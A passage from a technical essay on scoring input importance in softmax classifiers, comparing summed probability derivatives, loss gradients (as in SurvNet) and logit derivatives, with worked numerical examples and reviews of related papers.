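Because the derivatives sum to zero, the increases and decreases in probability are equal in total size. The sum of absolute derivatives is therefore twice the total increase. For x_2, class 1 gains probability at a rate of 0.379 and the other two classes lose it at the same combined rate, so the summed score is 0.758. For x_1, the score is 0.241.

This double counting can't change a ranking, because the factor of two is the same for every input at every data point. It matters when softmax outputs are compared or combined with outputs of another kind. The inputs of a two-class classifier get half the score with a single sigmoid output that they get with two softmax outputs. If a network predicts the type of weather through a softmax and the temperature through a separate output, the sum gives the weather type twice the weight it would have if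 each shift counted once. Halving the softmax part of the sum corrects this.

Substituting the formula for the probability derivatives shows what the sum measures. Since p_k is positive, it can be taken outside the absolute value:

S_i = Σ_k p_k |∂z_k/∂x_i − m_i|, where m_i = Σ_l p_l ∂z_l/∂x_i.

The score is the average distance of the logits' rates of change from their mean, with each class weighted by its probability. In the small network, the logits' rates lie further apart for x_2 than for x_1, so x_2 has the higher score for the probabilities, 0.758 to 0.241, although x_1 has the higher score for the logits, 8 to 2. (Squaring the distances instead gives a variance, which is the basis of the Fisher scores.)

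If an input changes only the logit of class k, at a rate g, the formula reduces to 2p_k(1 − p_k)|g|. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, uses this expression for a unit change in one logit and shows that it is at most one half, reached when p_k = 0.5. The expression doesn't include the number of other classes, so in a 1,000-class network, the changes in the 999 other probabilities together only double the score the input would get from p_k alone.

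### Two classes and the effect of confidence

With two classes, let g be the slope of the logit difference z_1 − z_2 with respect to an input. The mean rate lies between the two logits' rates, and the formula becomes

S = 2p_1p_2|g|.

At a given data point, 2p_1p_2 is the same for every input, so ranking the inputs by the sum gives the same order as ranking them by the size of g.

A ranking over a whole dataset is less reliable, because 2p_1p_2 shrinks as the outputs saturate. The product is 0.5 when both classes have probability 0.5, 0.18 when one class has probability 0.9, and about 0.02 when one has probability 0.99.

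Suppose a dataset contains two data points. At the first, p_1 = 0.5 and only input D affects the logit difference, with a slope of 1. At the second, p_1 = 0.99 and only input E affects the logit difference, with a slope of 10. D scores 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 at the first point, and E scores 2 × 0.0099 × 10 = 0.198 at the second. Averaging over the dataset halves both scores, so D still ranks above E, although E changes the logit difference ten times as fast. E would need a slope above 25 to score higher than D.

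Whether this is a fault depends on the size of the change that matters to the user. A very small change in D moves more probability than the same change in E, but for larger changes the order can reverse. If the slopes stay constant, lowering E by 0.46 reduces the probability of class 1 from 0.99 to 0.5, while changing D by 0.46 moves it only from 0.5 to 0.61 or 0.39. Raising E by 0.46 has almost no effect, because the probability is already close to 1.

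A well-trained classifier may be confident about most of its data, in which case a few uncertain predictions can account for most of an input's score. Suppose an input has a slope of 1 at each of 100 data points. If p_1 is 0.99 at 95 of them and 0.5 at the other five, those five contribute 57% of the input's score. If p_1 is 0.999 at the 95 confident points, the five contribute 93%.

Confidence can also change while the decisions stay the same. Nair includes in the softmax a factor that multiplies all logits, and a smaller factor spreads the probabilities more evenly without changing their order. Users often rescale the logits in this way after training, to correct a classifier that is too confident. Halving all the logits in the example above gives:

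| | D: probability of class 1 | D: score | E: probability of class 1 | E: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.20 |
| Halved logits | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.909 | 0.83 |

E now ranks first, although the more probable class at each data point is the same as before. With two classes, rescaling can't reorder the inputs at a single data point, because it multiplies all their scores by the same number. A dataset ranking based on summed probability derivatives partly reflects how confident the classifier is, so anyone reporting one should state whether the logits were rescaled.

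### Three classes and the neglect of rare ones

With more than two classes, the sum can put an input low even at a single data point because it acts on an improbable class. Suppose that a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Input A raises only the logit of class 1, at a rate of 1, and input B raises only the logit of class 3, at a rate of 4. For A, the mean rate is 0.9, so the derivative for class 1 is 0.90 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. For B, the mean rate is 0.04, so the derivative for class 3 is 0.01 × (4 − 0.04) = 0.0396. The full results are:

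| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit derivatives | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Probability derivatives | 0.09, −0.081, −0.009 | −0.036, −0.0036, 0.0396 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.180 | 0.079 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Root sum of squares | 0.121 | 0.054 |

All three rules give A more than twice the score of B, but B has the larger effect on the odds of a class (its probability divided by the total probability of the other classes). Raising B by 0.1 multiplies the odds of class 3 by 1.49 and lifts its probability from 1.0% to 1.5%, while raising A by the same amount multiplies the odds of class 1 by 1.11 and lifts its probability from 90.0% to 90.9%. If class 1 is a harmless mole and class 3 a malignant tumour, a doctor may care much more about the change that B produces.

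The effect of B also grows quickly as B increases. If the logits keep changing at the same rates, increasing B by 1 raises the probability of class 3 from 1% to 36%, whereas increasing A by 1 raises the probability of class 1 from 90% to 96%. A has the larger effect when the inputs are lowered, because lowering A by 1 reduces class 1 to 77%, while lowering B can reduce class 3 by at most 1 percentage point.

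The agreement between the three rules is weak evidence for A, because having only three softmax classes limits how much the rules can disagree. Each input's three derivatives sum to zero, so the largest in absolute value is as large as the other two together. It is therefore half the sum of the absolute derivatives, and ranking inputs by the largest or by the sum always gives the same order. The root sum of squares is between 0.61 and 0.71 times the sum, so it can reverse the order of two inputs only if their sums are within about 15% of each other.

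With four classes, the sum and the maximum of the absolute derivatives can rank two inputs differently. An input with derivatives of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 has a higher sum than one with 0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 (0.4 to 0.3), but a lower maximum (0.1 to 0.15). An experiment needs at least four classes to distinguish the two scores.

B scores low because we measure changes in probability, and a probability near 0 or 1 changes slowly. This would happen even if the probabilities didn't have to sum to one. Suppose the three outputs were separate sigmoids with the same values, and A and B changed the sigmoids' inputs at the same rates as they change the logits. A would change only the first output, at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, and B only the third, at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 4 = 0.0396. These scores are exactly half the softmax scores, because the softmax adds only the double counting,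 so the ratio of A's score to B's is the same. Scores based on logits aren't reduced when a probability is near 0 or 1, but any method that uses them has to handle changes common to all the logits.

### The sum as a distance between predictions

Statisticians have a standard measure of change in a distribution that matches the sum. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q over the same classes is

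½ Σ_k |q_k − p_k|.

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of classes. If input i changes by a small amount d, each p_k changes by about d·∂p_k/∂x_i, so the distance between the old and new predictions is about ½S_i|d|, where S_i is the sum of |∂p_k/∂x_i| over all classes. Half of S_i is therefore the rate at which the predicted distribution moves away from its current value as input i changes.

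For x_2 in the small network, this rate is 0.379. Raising x_2 by 0.1 changes the three probabilities from 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 to 0.665, 0.200 and 0.134. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.037, close to the 0.038 estimated from the derivatives. For x_1, the rate is 0.121, with classes 1 and 2 together gaining probability from class 3.

The dependence between outputs is not a problem when the sum is interpreted in terms of total variation, which is a measure for quantities that always sum to one. Two difficulties that the sum has in regression also disappear. Probabilities all have the same unit, so there is no need to choose how to convert between outputs. Duplicated outputs cause no problem either, because copies of a class have to share its probability.

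Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs, cats and horses. Input F has the derivatives 0.10, −0.05 and −0.05 for these classes, and input G has 0, 0.08 and −0.08. We then split the dog class into two equally probable breeds that neither input helps to tell apart. The derivatives for F become 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, and those for G become 0, 0, 0.08 and −0.08.

| | F, three classes | G, three classes | F, four classes | G, four classes |
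|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Root sum of squares | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.113 |

Only the sum keeps F first. The other two rules reverse the ranking because of a relabelling unrelated to either input. The case for using the sum instead of the other two rules is therefore stronger for softmax outputs than for regression.

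Song and Li's doubt is therefore too broad if it is aimed at the absolute sum. The constraint on the probabilities rules out adding signed derivatives and reading the K derivatives as K independent effects, but the absolute sum is still a sound measure of how much probability a small change in an input moves at one data point. The sum neglects rare classes and confident data points because it is measured in probabilities, where a rise from 1% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. This is appropriate for finding out how many predictions would change, but not for watching for an unlikely, dangerous outcome.

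### Marginal effects in the multinomial logit model

Econometricians face the same problem with the multinomial logit model, which is a softmax classifier with no hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the predictors, except that the logit of one class, the base outcome, is fixed at zero. A predictor's marginal effect on a class is the derivative of that class's probability with respect to the predictor. Because the probabilities sum to one, each predictor's marginal effects sum to zero across the classes.

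Rodríguez, in *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, uses a multinomial logit model to predict whether 1,717 young men were in school, at home or working in 1987. The predictors are education, work experience and whether the man was black. With school as the base outcome, the coefficients for being black are 0.813 for home and 0.311 for work. The average marginal effects are −0.018 for school, 0.059 for home and −0.041 for work. The model therefore predicts that black men were less likely to be working than other men with the same education and experience, even though the coefficient for work is positive.

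The probability of work falls because the logit for home rises much faster than the logit for work, at a rate of 0.813 compared with 0.311. When Rodríguez treats every man as not black, the average predicted probabilities are 0.063 for school, 0.166 for home and 0.771 for work. The mean rate of the logits, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.166 × 0.813 + 0.771 × 0.311 = 0.375. This exceeds the rate for work, so the probability of work falls at a rate of 0.771 × (0.375 − 0.311) = 0.049.

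The absolute values of the three average effects add up to 0.118. Half of this, 0.059, is the probability that shifts to home from the other two outcomes. This calculation takes absolute values only after averaging over the men. The effect on work ranged from −0.125 for some men to 0.059 for others, so positive and negative effects partly cancelled in the average. Ruck's rule, which takes absolute values at each data point before averaging, would give a higher score.

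In *Inequality and Total Effect Summary Measures for Nominal and Ordinal Variables*, Mize and Han (2025) propose a summary measure for sociologists called the total marginal effect, which is half the sum of the absolute effects. They divide by two because the effects sum to zero, and the measure therefore ranges from 0 to 1. In one example, they model how Americans rate their own health. An increase in age of one standard deviation, about 17 years, raises the probability of "poor" by 0.021 and of "fair" by 0.033, and lowers that of "good" by 0.009 and of "excellent" by 0.045. The total marginal effect is half of 0.108, or 0.054.

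Mize and Han read this as 5.4% of the sample moving to a different category. Strictly, this figure is the smallest share that would have to move to produce the new percentages. If some people moved from good health to excellent and the same number moved the other way, the percentages would not change. The same limit applies to softmax classifiers, where the sum measures the net movement of probability.

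Mize and Han relate their measure to an index of segregation that Duncan and Duncan published in 1955, before Ruck's rule. The index is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' shares in each category, such as men's and women's shares in each occupation. If a multinomial logit model predicts occupation from gender alone, its total marginal effect equals this index.

Halving also makes scores comparable between models with different numbers of outcomes. Mize and Han find that gender has a total effect of 0.056 on a yes-or-no question about free speech for atheists, 0.054 on confidence in organised religion (three possible answers), and 0.091 on views of the Bible (four possible answers). For the yes-or-no question, the total effect is the change in the probability of "yes".

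*Total Marginal Effects*, a tutorial for the statistics package marginaleffects, applies their ideas but averages the absolute effects over the outcomes instead of taking half the sum. In its model of self-rated health, a college degree changes the probabilities of the four categories by 0.087, 0.024, −0.084 and −0.027. The average is 0.055, while half the sum is 0.110. Both measures rank the predictors within a model identically. Across models, the average is misleading because it divides by the number of outcomes, so adding a category that nobody chooses would lower it.

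Mize and Han also calculate their effects from a change of realistic size, such as one standard deviation of age, whereas derivative-based scores assume a very small change. Half the sum of the absolute changes is then the exact total variation distance for that change. At the confident data point described earlier, lowering E by 0.46 would give a distance of 0.49, which is much larger than one would expect from the derivative of 0.099. This method requires at least one extra run of the model for every input, which is negligible for a survey with ten predictors but not for an image with 150,000 input values.

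## Differentiating the loss instead of the outputs

Song and Li differentiate the training loss, so they do not have to choose a rule for combining outputs. The loss L measures how far the outputs are from the correct answer. It is a single number for each example, however many outputs the network has, so each input x_j has only one derivative, ∂L/∂x_j. One backward pass computes this loss gradient for all the inputs. The definition is the same for regression and classification, and for any number of hidden layers.

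To score an input over n examples, they average either the absolute values or the squares:

(1/n) Σ_i |∂L_i/∂x_j| or (1/n) Σ_i (∂L_i/∂x_j)²,

where L_i is the loss on example i. All the results in their main text use the squares.

They check the scores on linear regression with one output. If the prediction is ŷ = Σ_j β_j x_j and the loss is ½(y − ŷ)², then ∂L/∂x_j = −(y − ŷ)β_j. Within each example, the error y − ŷ is the same for every input, so the first score is |β_j| times the mean absolute error, and the second is β_j² times the mean squared error. Both rank the inputs by the absolute size of their coefficients.

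With several outputs, the loss brings in a combining rule of its own. In linear regression with K outputs and half the sum of squared errors as the loss, ∂L/∂x_j = −Σ_k e_k β_kj, where e_k is the error in output k. If the errors in different outputs are uncorrelated, the mean squared score is

Σ_k β_kj² × (mean squared error of output k).

This is the sum of squares again, with each output weighted by how badly the model predicts it. In the earlier weather example, the derivatives of temperature and pressure are 2 and 1 for input A, and 1 and 2.5 for input B. If the model's typical errors are 2 °C and 0.5 hPa, A scores 16.25 and B 5.56. If they are 0.5 °C and 2 hPa, A scores 5 and B 25.25, although the derivatives are the same. Expressing the pressure in kilopascals changes this second pair of scores to 1.00 and 0.25, so the ranking still depends on the output units.

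### How SurvNet selects inputs

Song and Li use the score in SurvNet, a procedure for discarding irrelevant inputs while limiting the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. For example, if on average two of 20 selected inputs are irrelevant, the rate is 0.1.

SurvNet first adds surrogate inputs to the data. Their values come from the original data matrix in random order, so they look realistic but have no relation to the correct answers. SurvNet trains the network on the original and surrogate inputs and gives every input a loss-gradient score. It then removes the lowest-scoring inputs of either kind, continues training from the current weights, and scores the remaining inputs again.

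The surrogates show when to stop. If 5% of them are still in the network, about 5% of the irrelevant original inputs should be there too. Suppose there were p original inputs and q surrogates at the start, and r_1 originals and r_0 surrogates remain. The estimated false-discovery rate is

(r_0/q) × p / r_1.

Nobody knows how many of the p original inputs are irrelevant, so the formula treats them all as irrelevant, which tends to make the estimate too high. When the estimate falls to a chosen threshold, often 0.1, SurvNet drops the remaining surrogates and trains the final network.

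If SurvNet starts with 100 original inputs, 100 surrogates and a threshold of 0.1, its first estimate of the false discovery rate is 100/100 = 1. With r_0 surrogates and r_1 originals remaining, its fastest setting removes r_0 − 0.1r_1 inputs, rounded up, which is just enough to reach the threshold if all of them are surrogates. The first step therefore removes 90 inputs. If 52 are surrogates and 38 are originals, 48 surrogates and 62 originals remain, the estimate is 0.77, and the next step removes 42 inputs. If 3 surrogates and 30 originals remain several rounds later, the estimate is 3/30 = 0.1 and the elimination stops. If only 70 of the original inputs were irrelevant, about 2.1 of them should have survived, since 3% of the surrogates did, and the true rate would be nearer 0.07.

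This estimate is accurate if irrelevant original inputs and surrogates receive similar scores, regardless of which scoring method is used. SurvNet could therefore use Ruck's sum instead of the loss gradient. An accurate false-discovery estimate is evidence that the surrogates work, but the number of relevant inputs SurvNet keeps is better evidence of how well the loss gradient measures importance.

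Other methods control false discoveries with output derivatives. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, sums the signed derivatives of a single output over the data and combines the results from separate parts of the dataset. As the number of inputs grows, the suitably scaled scores of irrelevant inputs approach a normal distribution centred on zero, which allows approximate control. The proof excludes discrete inputs and some kinds of correlation, and it does not guarantee that the method will find the relevant inputs. Signed derivatives can still cancel across examples. *GRIP2* (2026), which proposes another selection method, includes a baseline that avoids this by averaging the absolute output derivatives.

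### Simulations and real data

Song and Li tested SurvNet on simulated data with 784 inputs, of which 64 were relevant. They repeated each simulation 25 times with a threshold of 0.1, using a network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units.

Three of the tasks had two classes. In the first, the inputs were independent, and the relevant ones had a different mean in each class. The second had the same kind of difference, but its inputs were the pixels of handwritten zeros, which are correlated. In the third, the relevant inputs had the same mean in both classes and differed only in their variance. The fourth task was a regression in which the answer depended on linear and curved functions of the relevant inputs and on a few products of pairs. The averages were:

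| Task | Relevant inputs kept, of 64 | Irrelevant inputs kept | Actual false-discovery rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 61.92 | 7.44 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| Correlated inputs | 59.36 | 7.52 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| Different variances | 23.00 | 3.40 | 0.114 | 0.076 |
| Regression | 63.96 | 7.20 | 0.097 | 0.094 |

The actual rates are close to the threshold in all four tasks, but SurvNet removed almost two-thirds of the relevant inputs when only the variances differed. Before any elimination, the network for that task misclassified 49.42% of the test examples, little better than guessing. Song and Li explain that such a network couldn't yet be used to identify the relevant inputs, so SurvNet removed many of them early. The inputs it kept were still enough to reduce the error to 0.47%. A t-test, which detects differences in means, found an average of only 0.20 of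 the 64 relevant inputs.

In images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, SurvNet selected pixels in four regions where the digits tend to differ, including the top, which is closed in a 9 and often open in a 4. Over 25 runs it selected an average of 114 pixels, and any two runs shared about 77% of their selections. Using the same surrogates every time raised the overlap only to 79%, so most of the variation came from training the network.

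In another experiment, the inputs were the activity of 1,046 genes in 5,282 mouse brain cells, and the classes were two stages in the development of one cell type. With a threshold of 0.01, SurvNet selected 145 genes in one run. Sixteen of these had similar average activity at both stages, but for 14 of them the variance differed between the stages, according to a statistical test. The test error fell from 0.083% to 0.076%. This is a difference of less than one cell in a test set of about 1,056, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the selection.

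The experiments show that loss gradients can identify relevant inputs, but they don't test whether the loss handles several outputs better than the sum does. The regression has one output, and every classification task in the main text has two classes. With two softmax classes, the loss gradient and the sum rank the inputs identically at every data point. Song and Li also don't report results for Ruck's score on those tasks.

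### The loss gradient of a softmax classifier

The usual loss for a softmax classifier is the cross-entropy, L = −ln p_c, where c is the true class. Its derivative is −(∂p_c/∂x_j)/p_c, and substituting the earlier formula for the probability derivatives gives

∂L/∂x_j = Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x_j − ∂z_c/∂x_j = Σ_k (p_k − t_k) ∂z_k/∂x_j,

where t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The size of the loss gradient is the rate at which the true class's probability changes, as a proportion of that probability.

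With two classes, this size is (1 − p_c)|g|, where g is the slope of the logit difference. Ruck's sum is 2p_c(1 − p_c)|g|. At a given data point, each is |g| times a factor that is the same for every input, so the rankings agree.

In a two-class task, the loss gradient is the sum divided by 2p_c, where p_c is the probability the classifier gives the true class. The two scores therefore weight the examples in a dataset differently. If the classifier is right, p_c is between 0.5 and 1, and the loss gradient is between half the sum and the whole of it. If p_c is only 0.01, the loss gradient is 50 times the sum. Most of any disagreement between the two scores therefore comes from misclassified examples.

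With more than two classes, the ranking of the inputs at a single data point can depend on the label. The next table gives the size of the loss gradient for the small worked network at its first data point and for the three-class example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. In the three-class example, input A raises the logit of class 1 and input B raises the logit of class 3.

| True class | x_1 | x_2 | A | B |
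|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 3.96 |

Within each column, the network, inputs and prediction stay the same, and only the true class changes. Yet x_2 ranks above x_1 when the true class is 1 or 2, and below it when the true class is 3. B scores less than half as much as A when the true class is 1, and more than four times as much when it is 3.

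### When the loss gradient equals the sum

These differences disappear on average if the predicted probabilities are correct, meaning that examples with given input values belong to each class as often as the classifier predicts. The loss gradient for true class c has size |∂p_c/∂x_j|/p_c, and that class occurs with probability p_c. The expected size is therefore

Σ_c p_c × |∂p_c/∂x_j|/p_c = Σ_c |∂p_c/∂x_j|,

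which is Ruck's sum.

For A, the average over the three labels is 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.18. For B, it is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 3.96 = 0.079. Both equal the sums of absolute derivatives found earlier. The mean absolute loss gradient is thus no escape from the sum that Song and Li considered problematic for softmax outputs: where the classifier's probabilities are right, the two have the same expected value. (Averaging the squares instead gives the diagonal of the input Fisher information.)

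The loss gradient takes one backward pass per example, while the full set of probability derivatives takes K − 1, or 999 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. However, using the loss gradient adds random variation, because each example contributes the result for one label instead of an average over all labels.

That variation can be large when the classifier is confident. At the data point where class 1 has probability 0.99 and input E changes the logit difference at a rate of 10, the loss gradient is 0.1 if the label is class 1 and 9.9 if it is class 2. The expected value is 0.198, and half of it comes from the 1% of examples in class 2. In a sample of 100 such examples, there is a 37% chance that none belongs to class 2, in which case E's score is 0.1. The score is 0.198 with one class 2 example and 0.296 with two.

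Squaring the loss gradient makes the score depend even more on the rare errors. For E, its square is 0.01 when the classifier is right and 98 when it is wrong, so one error counts as much as about 9,800 correct predictions. A few mislabelled examples could determine which inputs rank highest.

### Importance to the network or to its errors

Real classifiers often give probabilities that are too high or too low, especially on their own training data, where Song and Li calculate their scores. A large network can fit those examples almost perfectly. Every p_k is then close to t_k, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the inputs approach zero, even though the outputs still depend on the inputs. Most of the remaining score comes from the examples the network fits worst, which may be unusual or wrongly labelled.

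In the two-class example with D and E, if both labels are correct, D has a loss gradient of 0.5 and E has one of 0.1, compared with sums of 0.5 and 0.198. D's lead is larger under the loss gradient because the network classifies E's example correctly. But lowering E by 0.46 raises the loss on that example by 0.68, while the gradient predicts only 0.046. The same change to D raises the loss by 0.26, close to the predicted 0.23. The loss gradient doesn't solve the problem of saturation, and it makes the problem somewhat worse on correctly classified examples.

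The single-cell data illustrate how much the errors can matter. With two classes, each cell's weight is 1 − p_c, which never exceeds its loss. The average test loss before elimination was 0.0042, so the average weight was at most 0.0042. The network misclassified 0.083% of the cells, and each of these had a weight of at least 0.5. Fewer than one cell in a thousand therefore accounted for at least about a tenth of the total weight on the test data.

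The loss gradient depends on the labels, which is a defect when the scores are meant to show which inputs a trained network uses, because relabelling the data changes the scores without changing the network. The loss gradient is better suited to finding the inputs that drive the network's errors, such as the measurements behind a set of wrong diagnoses. It is also a reasonable way to decide which inputs to discard, if it is computed on examples the network has not trained on and the network's probabilities are roughly right on those examples.

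We can remove the dependence on labels, still with little computation, by drawing a label at random from the predicted probabilities and differentiating the loss for that label. By the calculation above, the average size of this gradient is Ruck's sum, even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. A single draw still gives a noisy estimate when the prediction is confident, so each example may need several draws.

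### Later tests of SurvNet

*scFSNN* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied the mean absolute loss gradient to problems with more classes. It follows SurvNet's procedure but scores genes on cells held out from training. It also estimates the number of irrelevant genes instead of assuming that every gene is irrelevant. Half of the irrelevant genes should score below the surrogates' median score, so the method counts the genes below that median and doubles the result.

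They compared the two methods on eight single-cell datasets, seven of which had between three and nine classes. SurvNet selected the fewest genes on every dataset, but its predictions were less accurate than those of scFSNN. On human pancreas cells of six types, for which biologists had already identified 50 marker genes among those tested, the results were:

| Method | Genes selected | Known markers among them | Accuracy |
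|---|---|---|---|
| SurvNet | 134 | 26 | 98.4% |
| scFSNN | 624 | 42 | 98.9% |

The loss gradient therefore works on problems with several classes. These results can't show whether it works better than the sum, because Peng and colleagues didn't test the sum and both methods in the table use loss gradients. A direct comparison would run the same procedure once with each score, on the same data with at least three classes.

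SurvNet's results also depend on how well its first network fits the data. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable deep neural network identifies robust biomarkers for diseases with mechanistic insights*, tested SurvNet on the four original simulations and two harder regressions, and found that it performed poorly when the initial error was high. On a regression with stronger nonlinear effects, SurvNet identified as few as 17% of the relevant inputs. They also repeated the original regression with 5,000 examples and more irrelevant inputs. The share of the 64 relevant inputs that SurvNet identified fell from 96% with 784 inputs to 65% with 4,000 and 29% with 10,000.

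Hu and colleagues were promoting their own method, DeepVaris, which found 92% of the relevant inputs in the hardest of these cases. DeepVaris trains a second network to find a small set of inputs that preserves the first network's predictions. They also tested HiDe-MK, which scores inputs by output derivatives. It found far fewer relevant inputs than DeepVaris in two of the classification tasks. This is weak evidence against output derivatives because HiDe-MK also differs from SurvNet in how it generates irrelevant inputs for comparison, and the tasks again had only two classes.

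## Scoring each class separately, before or after the softmax

The sum of absolute derivatives and the loss gradient each give an input one score for all the classes together. Many researchers prefer to score each class separately, because an input can matter for one class and not for another. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier suspects melanoma learns little from a score that mixes melanoma's derivatives with those of two harmless diagnoses. The simplest way to separate the classes is to choose one and report its row of the Jacobian, as Simonyan and colleagues did for photographs. Takenaga and colleagues examined every input for each of the ten digits.

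Scoring each output separately leaves little else to decide for a regression network. A classifier, however, has both a logit and a probability for each class, and differentiating one instead of the other can reverse the ranking of the inputs, as it does for class 1 in the small worked network.

### Why many methods use logits

The usual argument for logits is that they don't saturate. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument for DeepLIFT, which compares the output with its value at a reference input, such as a blank image, and divides the difference among the inputs. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x_1 + x_2 and both inputs are 0 at the reference, where the output is 0.5. If x_1 is 100 and x_2 stays at 0, the output is almost 1 and x_1 receives the whole difference of about 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each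 receives about 0.25. The score of x_1 halves only because x_2 also raises the output. If DeepLIFT divides up the value before the sigmoid instead, x_1 receives 100 in both cases.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, repeat the argument for a revised version of the method and add that the attenuation can mislead anyone comparing scores across examples. The attenuation is stronger for derivatives than for DeepLIFT scores. At x_1 = 100, the sigmoid's slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so both inputs have derivatives of practically zero.

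Logits are also more convenient. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that programmers using PyTorch, a common software library, usually build classifiers without the final softmax. Explanation tools then differentiate the logits, even when a method's inventors intended it for probabilities. The practice continues with language models, which use a softmax over their whole vocabulary to choose each token (a word or word fragment). For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores a prompt's tokens with derivatives of the answer's logit alone.

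### Adding the same function to every logit

The main objection to using logits is that their derivatives can change while every prediction stays the same. If we add any function of the inputs, u(x), to all the logits, the probabilities don't change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the derivative of each logit becomes ∂z_k/∂x_i + ∂u/∂x_i, and we can choose u to make this whatever we like for any one class.

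Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same function u to every logit leaves the derivatives of the probabilities unchanged. Each derivative depends on the difference between one logit's rate of change and the weighted average rate across all the logits. Adding u adds ∂u/∂x_i to both, so it cancels in the subtraction.

In the small network, let u(x) = −3x_1. The logits at the first data point change from 3.5, 2.5 and 2 to 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the probabilities remain 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The derivatives are:

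| | x_1, original | x_2, original | x_1, shifted | x_2, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit of class 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Logit of class 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.088 | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.379 |

Input x_1 is the more important input for the logit of class 1 in the original network, but it has no effect on that logit in the changed one. Its summed score falls from four times that of x_2 to half that of x_2. The two networks make identical predictions.

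The same problem affects comparisons within one network. In the classifier with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, input A raises the logit of class 1 at a rate of 1, and input B raises that of class 3 at a rate of 4. If a third input, C, raises all three logits at a rate of 5, changing C can't affect any probability, yet its absolute logit derivatives sum to 15, against 1 for A and 4 for B. C also has the largest logit derivative for each class, so choosing one class doesn't avoid the problem.

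Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a shift into VGG19, an image classifier trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by ten and added the result to every logit. Then they applied Grad-CAM, which finds the important regions of an image by differentiating a class's output with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels.

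With logits, the map for "soccer ball" moved to the top left corner of the image, far from the ball. The map for "maze" highlighted the same corner, and so did a map for a picture of a dog. The maps based on probabilities didn't change. These three examples only illustrate a result that the algebra already proves. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could put an altered network in a public repository to undermine confidence in it, and that no one could detect the change from its predictions. Further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

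### How large the shift is in ordinary networks

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made the same observation earlier. They concluded that the derivatives of a single logit are meaningless on their own and advised practitioners to avoid using them. But they were also puzzled that logit maps of ordinary networks often do highlight the object in the picture.

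In their explanation, e^(z_k) is, up to a constant factor, the network's implicit estimate of how common such an image is within class k. On this view, the derivatives of the logit show which changes would make the image more typical of the class, and these may not be the changes that distinguish the class from others. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on small photographs in 100 classes and pushed the implicit estimate either towards the real distribution of images or away from it. They then set the pixels that had the smallest derivatives to the image's average pixel value and recorded the accuracy.

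The network with the improved estimate identified unimportant pixels better than an ordinary network did, and the one with the worsened estimate did worst. The improved network's derivatives even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own derivatives did. This fits the idea that logit derivatives partly describe the images instead of the classifier's decisions. The improved network's derivatives may also have just been less noisy, since another network, trained only with a penalty on large derivatives, did well too.

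There is a further reason why a large shift common to all classes is unlikely to arise by accident. In most classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight from hidden unit m to logit k is h_m(p_k − t_k), where t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the total of the weights leaving a hidden unit. The total begins as a sum of small random numbers that largely cancel, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. (Training methods that rescale the step for each weight separately don't preserve the total exactly.)

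The mean of all the logits therefore usually changes little with the input. But the logits of a few plausible classes can still share a large part of their derivatives. Suppose a bird classifier has 200 classes, and only two are plausible for a given photograph. An input describing the beak raises only their logits, each at a rate of 1. The mean logit then rises at a rate of only 0.01, but a map of either class's logit derivatives will highlight the beak, even though that input is useless for choosing between the two.

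*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives an example from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related method that passes a class's score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced almost the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals in each.

### Probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds

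Differentiating the probability removes anything the logits have in common. So does differentiating its logarithm:

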